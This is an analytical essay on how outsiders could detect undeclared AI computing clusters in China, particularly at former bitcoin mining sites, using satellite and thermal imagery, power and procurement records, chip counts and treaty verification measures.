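Cooling equipment is the most useful thing to look for. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 MW of heat. Such a site could fit into a building of 2,000 square metres, but would normally need a row of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers outside. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building would look unusual. At a 1 MW site, the air-cooled chillers resemble those on a hospital or hotel. A site of 100 kilowatts (kW) fits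 inside a 12-metre container and has no distinctive equipment outside.

These American comparisons are less of a problem in a mountain valley in Sichuan, where few hotels could be mistaken for a data centre. A 1 MW chiller plant beside an old mining shed would be unusual enough to justify a closer look, but analysts would notice it only if they were already watching the site.

The main test of how small a site satellites can find comes from a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample evidently had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be well below 10 MW.

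The perfect score for large sites is hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many there were. If there were ten and the classifier found them all, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. With thirty sites, the lower limit would be about 90%. They also don't report a false-alarm rate, which matters a great deal in a search of hundreds of old mines, because a classifier that flagged every large building would also get a perfect score for large sites.

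Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are "mostly detectable" if their owners aren't hiding them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They acknowledge that the figure is based on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

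The estimate that 10 MW can power 10,000 H100s is generous. Vertiv, which includes cooling and spare capacity, estimates that a 10 MW connection supports only 4,000 to 5,500. The type of chip matters even more. Based on manufacturers' claimed peak speeds, matching 10,000 H100s would take about 32 MW with Huawei's Atlas 950 cabinets but less than 7 MW with Nvidia's GB200 racks, excluding cooling in both cases. A cluster of Chinese chips is therefore easier to spot than an equally powerful cluster of smuggled Nvidia chips.

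Newer chips will make the search harder. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of power for computing, or about 1.2 kW each. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW in late 2028, or 0.44 kW each. A 10 MW site would hold about 8,400 H100-equivalents at the first rate and about 23,000 at the second. If satellites keep missing sites below 10 MW, the amount of computing that a missed site can hold will nearly triple in about two years.

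Epoch AI's catalogue shows some of what researchers can find using satellite images, permits and company documents. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the sites it covers hold about 15% of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that the catalogue may miss obscure sites and many below 100 MW. Most of the other 85% of chips are probably in ordinary data centres that nobody is hiding. The catalogue is useful as a list of declared sites, but the 15% figure doesn't show how much a determined search would find.

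Epoch AI's *Data Centers* treats buildings with a shared owner as one data centre if they are less than about 10 kilometres apart. This rule would be useful for searching former mining sites, because several sheds along a valley might each be too small to attract attention and still belong to the same operator.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses similar methods to follow some of the largest AI sites as they expand. Finding a 15 MW conversion among old sheds is much harder, because a hyperscale campus covers a large area and grows for years, while a former mine may need only new equipment inside an existing building.

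Images in ordinary light also can't show whether a finished hall is running. SynMax's *Muskogee's First Data Hall Is Already Live* (2026) describes a 100 MW hall in Oklahoma that a commercial database listed as under construction, with a start date of 31 July. SynMax's own satellite monitoring showed only gradual change, but a drone flight on 15 July found the hall running. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, so it has an interest in making satellites look inadequate, but the limitation is real. A foreign analyst can't check a site in Xinjiang the same way without permission to fly a drone there.

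Thermal satellites may partly solve this problem. The British company SatVu says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that it can tell when a data centre starts up from the heat of its chillers and substations. DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu's images show details down to 3.5 metres by day or night, and that a future group of satellites could pass over the same site up to 20 times a day. These claims, too, come from a seller. Even if they are right, a working bitcoin mine also turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so thermal images alone may not distinguish it from an AI data centre.

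### What a mining past changes

A list of former mines saves an analyst from checking every industrial park in western China. The analyst knows where to look, roughly how much power each of the larger sites could draw, and what it looked like before the ban.

The list makes these sites easy to search, but they are not especially likely places for a cluster. Nobody has found a former mine that became an AI data centre, and a company with chips to install can often rent a half-empty data hall instead. A government planning a secret project would also know that foreigners had the list, and might avoid the sites on it. Finding nothing at the old mines would therefore be weak evidence that there are no undeclared clusters elsewhere in the country.

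Reusing a former mine also removes some of the usual signs of a new data centre. A new site needs cleared land, a substation and a power line, which take months to build and are easy to see, but a former mine may already have them. Operators can also train models without backup generators. Cooling is then the only one of Epoch AI's three main features left to look for, and it may also be inconspicuous if the operator uses the miners' old fans to cool Huawei's older air-cooled chips.

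A bigger conversion would be hard to miss. Converting the Helios mine in Texas took about 18 months and up to 1,350 people. An analyst with monthly images of a remote valley would have many chances to notice a project even a tenth that size.

False alarms are the main drawback. Chinese bitcoin miners were still drawing 3 to 4 gigawatts (GW) in late 2025, some of it probably at the sites on the list. From a distance, an illegal mine looks much like an undeclared AI cluster. It has warm roofs and turning fans and draws steady power around the clock, and its owner has good reason to keep it off any register.

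Koopmanschap and Barten argue that images and power records are independent, so combining them narrows a search more than using either alone. This is reasonable for a random building, which is unlikely to have both an unusual roof and an unusual electricity bill by accident. It is much less true of a former bitcoin mine, because if illegal miners have moved back in, they will produce both signs, and the second will add almost nothing to the first. An analyst searching these sites needs evidence that distinguishes AI computing from mining, rather than more evidence of activity.

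A hydropower site that empties every winter is probably a bitcoin mine, because few AI operators could afford to leave their equipment idle. A site that keeps running when bitcoin's price is too low to cover the cost of electricity is less likely to be a mine, though a miner with very cheap power might also carry on. Sudden swings in load would also distinguish a training cluster, but they wouldn't show up in monthly bills, so the analyst would need load readings taken at short intervals, either at the site or by the grid company.

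### A worked example

Suppose that one in every 500 former mining sites contains an undeclared AI cluster. Suppose also that a satellite search raises an alarm at 95% of sites with a cluster and at 5% of sites without one. All three numbers are invented for illustration, and the first in particular could be much too high. The probability that a site with an alarm really has a cluster is

(0.95 × 0.002) ÷ (0.95 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.998) ≈ 0.037,

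or about 4%. The result seems low for a method that is right 95% of the time, but it is easy to see in whole numbers. Among 500 sites there is one cluster, which the search will probably find, and about 25 other sites that set off the alarm by mistake. The analyst has some 26 suspects, and at most one of them is real.

Suppose the analyst finds a second sign at one of these sites, such as a delivery of liquid-cooling equipment, that is ten times more likely at a real cluster than at a site with a false alarm. The odds that the site is a real cluster rise from about 1:26 to 10:26, a probability of about 28%. A third independent sign of the same strength would raise the probability to 79%. The table shows how the first two results change with the false-alarm rate.

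| False-alarm rate | Probability after the satellite alarm | After a second sign, ten times likelier at a real cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 66% |
| 5% | 4% | 28% |
| 20% | 1% | 9% |

The last row may be the most realistic for old mines in Xinjiang, where illegal miners have been active. The calculation also requires the second sign to be ten times more likely at a training cluster than at a site without one, even if that site is a working bitcoin mine. A high electricity bill would not meet this requirement, because the mine would have one too. A purchase of fast network switches would be better evidence, since miners need only a modest internet connection.

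A clean result is more informative than an alarm, at least for large sites. It lowers the probability of a cluster at the site from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 9,500. This assumes the 95% detection rate, which has some support only above 10 MW. The classifier found nothing at 1 MW stations, so a clean image of one barely changes the probability.

### Power, purchases and people

Even an observer who can get electricity records may not be able to tell a training cluster from other heavy users of power. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the pattern to look for as a high, flat load that hardly changes between day and night. Data centres have this pattern, but so do smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. In the United States, officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. A steady 10 MW load would be hard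 to notice in a Chinese industrial park full of smelters.

Foreigners would need the grid company to hand over its records, and a site with its own generator might not appear in them. Monitoring internet traffic would reveal little, since a training run needs hardly any outside connection. Sensors that detect vibration or noise from cooling equipment have to be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion about a site but can't locate an unknown one.

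Purchases are more promising because a foreign analyst can trace some of them without help. Even China's army publishes tenders. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of the army's AI-related procurement documents, published over three years, and finds that the army is acquiring advanced American chips. Bloomberg's investigation of planned data centres in Xinjiang also relied on tenders and investment approvals. A truly secret project would not publish a tender, but a company that is only avoiding export controls might, as those in Xinjiang did.

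An analyst could search such documents for the names of former mining companies, the parks where they operated, or the owners of nearby dams. The strongest evidence would be purchases of equipment that an AI cluster needs and a bitcoin mine doesn't, such as liquid-cooling units and very fast network switches. Transformers and power cables would be weak evidence, since a returning miner might buy them too.

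Equipment shortages outside China are a weaker clue. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a warning that delivery times for Chinese generators and transformers may lengthen as China quietly diverts them to its own data centres. But the worldwide boom in data-centre construction would also lengthen delivery times, and even a shortage caused by diversion wouldn't show which valley to search.

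People who work on a project know more about its purpose than a satellite image can show. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence among six main ways to check compliance with rules on AI. These three need no new technology. Whistleblowing works best when many people know about a violation and some of them object to it, while interviews work only if staff can't lie convincingly. These methods may work better at former mines, because converting one brings in builders and engineers from outside, and strangers are noticeable there. Of the three, only intelligence work is possible without China's consent, though a worker could always contact a foreign reporter.

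### Counting chips

An analyst could also start by estimating how many chips are missing. The 6.4 GW that Chinese miners drew in 2021 could run far more AI chips than China is known to have. The number it could run depends on the power allowed for each chip, as the table shows. The 130 MW in the third row is a working assumption that falls between what the chips alone need and what a complete site needs.

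| Basis | Power per 100,000 H100s | H100s that 6.4 GW could run |
|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten's round figure | 100 MW | 6.4 million |
| Google's Omaha site, computing only | 119 MW | 5.4 million |
| Working assumption | 130 MW | 4.9 million |
| Vertiv's estimate of grid capacity | 183 to 244 MW | 2.6 to 3.5 million |

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI attributes to China 1.12 million of the 20.2 million chips it counts. On the working assumption, 1.12 million H100s would need about 1.5 GW, less than a quarter of the power the miners used, so chips seem to be much scarcer than power.

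Koopmanschap and Barten give no date for the figure of 1.12 million chips and do not say whether a weaker chip counts as much as an H100. China's own figure for June 2026 is equivalent to about 2.2 million H100s, nearly twice as many. The two counts may cover different dates or different kinds of chip. If Epoch AI's 1.12 million is a plain count that includes many weaker Chinese chips, the gap in computing power is even wider.

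Huawei's chips also weaken the comparison. In Atlas 950 cabinets, the old mining load of 6.4 GW would run only about 2 million H100-equivalents before allowing for cooling, slightly less than China says it has. The same power could run several times China's stated total if all the chips were H100s. This matters little to operators, because China has far more electricity than the miners ever used and they don't have to build clusters at former mines.

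Tracking chips would probably narrow the search more than tracking power, because one cluster makes up a larger share of China's chips than of its electricity use. Ten thousand H100s are about 0.9% of 1.12 million chips, or 0.5% of the larger total China reports. They would draw about 13 MW, which is 0.1% of the electricity used by China's internet data services and 0.001% of all China's electricity. The cluster's share of chips is therefore four to eight times its share of data-centre power.

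Neither Epoch AI's chip total nor the Chinese government's is accurate enough to reveal an undeclared cluster. The two differ by more than a million chips, enough to fill about 130 sites the size of the average mine that Inner Mongolia closed. Counting chips is more useful for setting an upper limit on a hidden cluster's size. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to particular companies, and Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too. They estimate that this would leave around a million chips untraced, which is roughly the size of the largest hidden cluster that could exist anywhere.

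Outsiders know least about the chips in China, the country they most want to search, because those chips are among the ones Epoch AI has not traced to a company.

The supply of the best foreign chips is easier to watch. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three firms make the fast memory these chips use. American rules already require exporters to find out who will end up using their chips. But *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, a Washington research group that studies illicit networks, finds gaps in enforcement and calls for closer checks on resellers, particularly in South-East Asia. A shipment of these chips traced from a reseller to a company in Hami would be a far better lead than any satellite alarm, because it could not be mining equipment.

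This method does not work for Chinese chips without China's help. Buyers of Huawei's chips never deal with a foreign exporter, so the relevant records belong to Huawei and its customers. The share of such chips in Chinese data centres is growing.

### Verification under an agreement

Most proposals for verifying an international agreement on AI prioritise tracking chips over tracking data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking both but expect chips to be the more reliable target, because chips come from a small number of factories and secret data centres may be hard to find. They also expect better methods of distributed training, in which separate data centres train one model together.

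Distributed training would make small mines more important. A group of sites with a few hundred or a few thousand chips each could do the work of a large cluster, and each might be too small for satellites to detect. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a group that could contribute to a large training run, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. Sites in different valleys would need connections good enough to exchange their results, and many former mines don't have them.

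Inspectors could start by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Chips might later report their own location by answering signals from servers around the world. Because light takes time to travel through optical fibre, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,000 kilometres from the server. This method could show that a chip registered in Singapore had left, but not which mine in Xinjiang it had gone to. It would also fail if someone extracted the secret key the chip uses to identify itself, which Scher and Thiergart consider the main security risk.

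Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from checking what known ones are doing. Three of their six methods, built-in chip features, network taps and power sensors, apply to chips that inspectors can already reach. They include satellite images and public documents only as less robust supplements. That seems right for a treaty, where one government has to be confident enough to limit its own AI work, but it understates the value of satellite images to an analyst without a treaty, who has few other tools.

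Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into keeping known chips under control, bringing new chips under control, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect finding hidden chips to become impossible first as the computing needed for a dangerous model falls. But if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, they have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. Former mines would then matter mainly as places to store or run chips set aside before the agreement.

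*AI 2040*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. Its scenario includes a covert Chinese programme, built under a hydroelectric dam, that probably fails. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post, quotes the group's estimate that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it started a year before the deal. The group gives this range an 80% chance of containing the true figure.

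Of Epoch AI's present total of 20.2 million, that would be about 20,000 to 280,000 chips. The lower figure would fill two or three sites the size of Inner Mongolia's average closed mine, and the upper one about 35. The group's own median is much higher, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, because its scenario has far more chips in the world by then. That median also does not account for the chance that the project is found later. The group says its members disagreed about covert projects and remain very uncertain, so these numbers indicate only how large a diversion a search might have to deal with.

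Governments can make some preparations without any agreement. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing unilaterally, and that officials use the existing dialogue with China to prepare for verification. A cheap first step for former mines would be to map the sites now and regularly collect images of those above 10 MW. Without these earlier images, an analyst who starts looking in 2028 will have trouble telling when a chiller was installed or whether a hall was ever empty.

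Declared clusters will soon offer more places to hide undeclared chips. According to OODA Loop's *China targets fourfold boost in AI computing capacity by 2030*, China's industry ministry plans to reach 9,800 exaflops of AI computing by 2030, about four and a half times the level of June 2026, with some clusters of 100,000 chips or more. Ten thousand undeclared chips could fit in one hall of such a campus, where satellite images would show nothing unusual and the electricity bill would be close to the expected amount. Finding them would require going inside to count the chips, or checking what they were doing.

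A right to visit suspicious sites at short notice would also settle most doubts about old mines, because an inspector can tell mining machines from AI servers at a glance. This would resolve the false alarms that make the satellite search so weak. Several of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such visits. In the worked example, with 26 suspects among 500 sites, a team that visited one suspect a day could check them all in less than a month.
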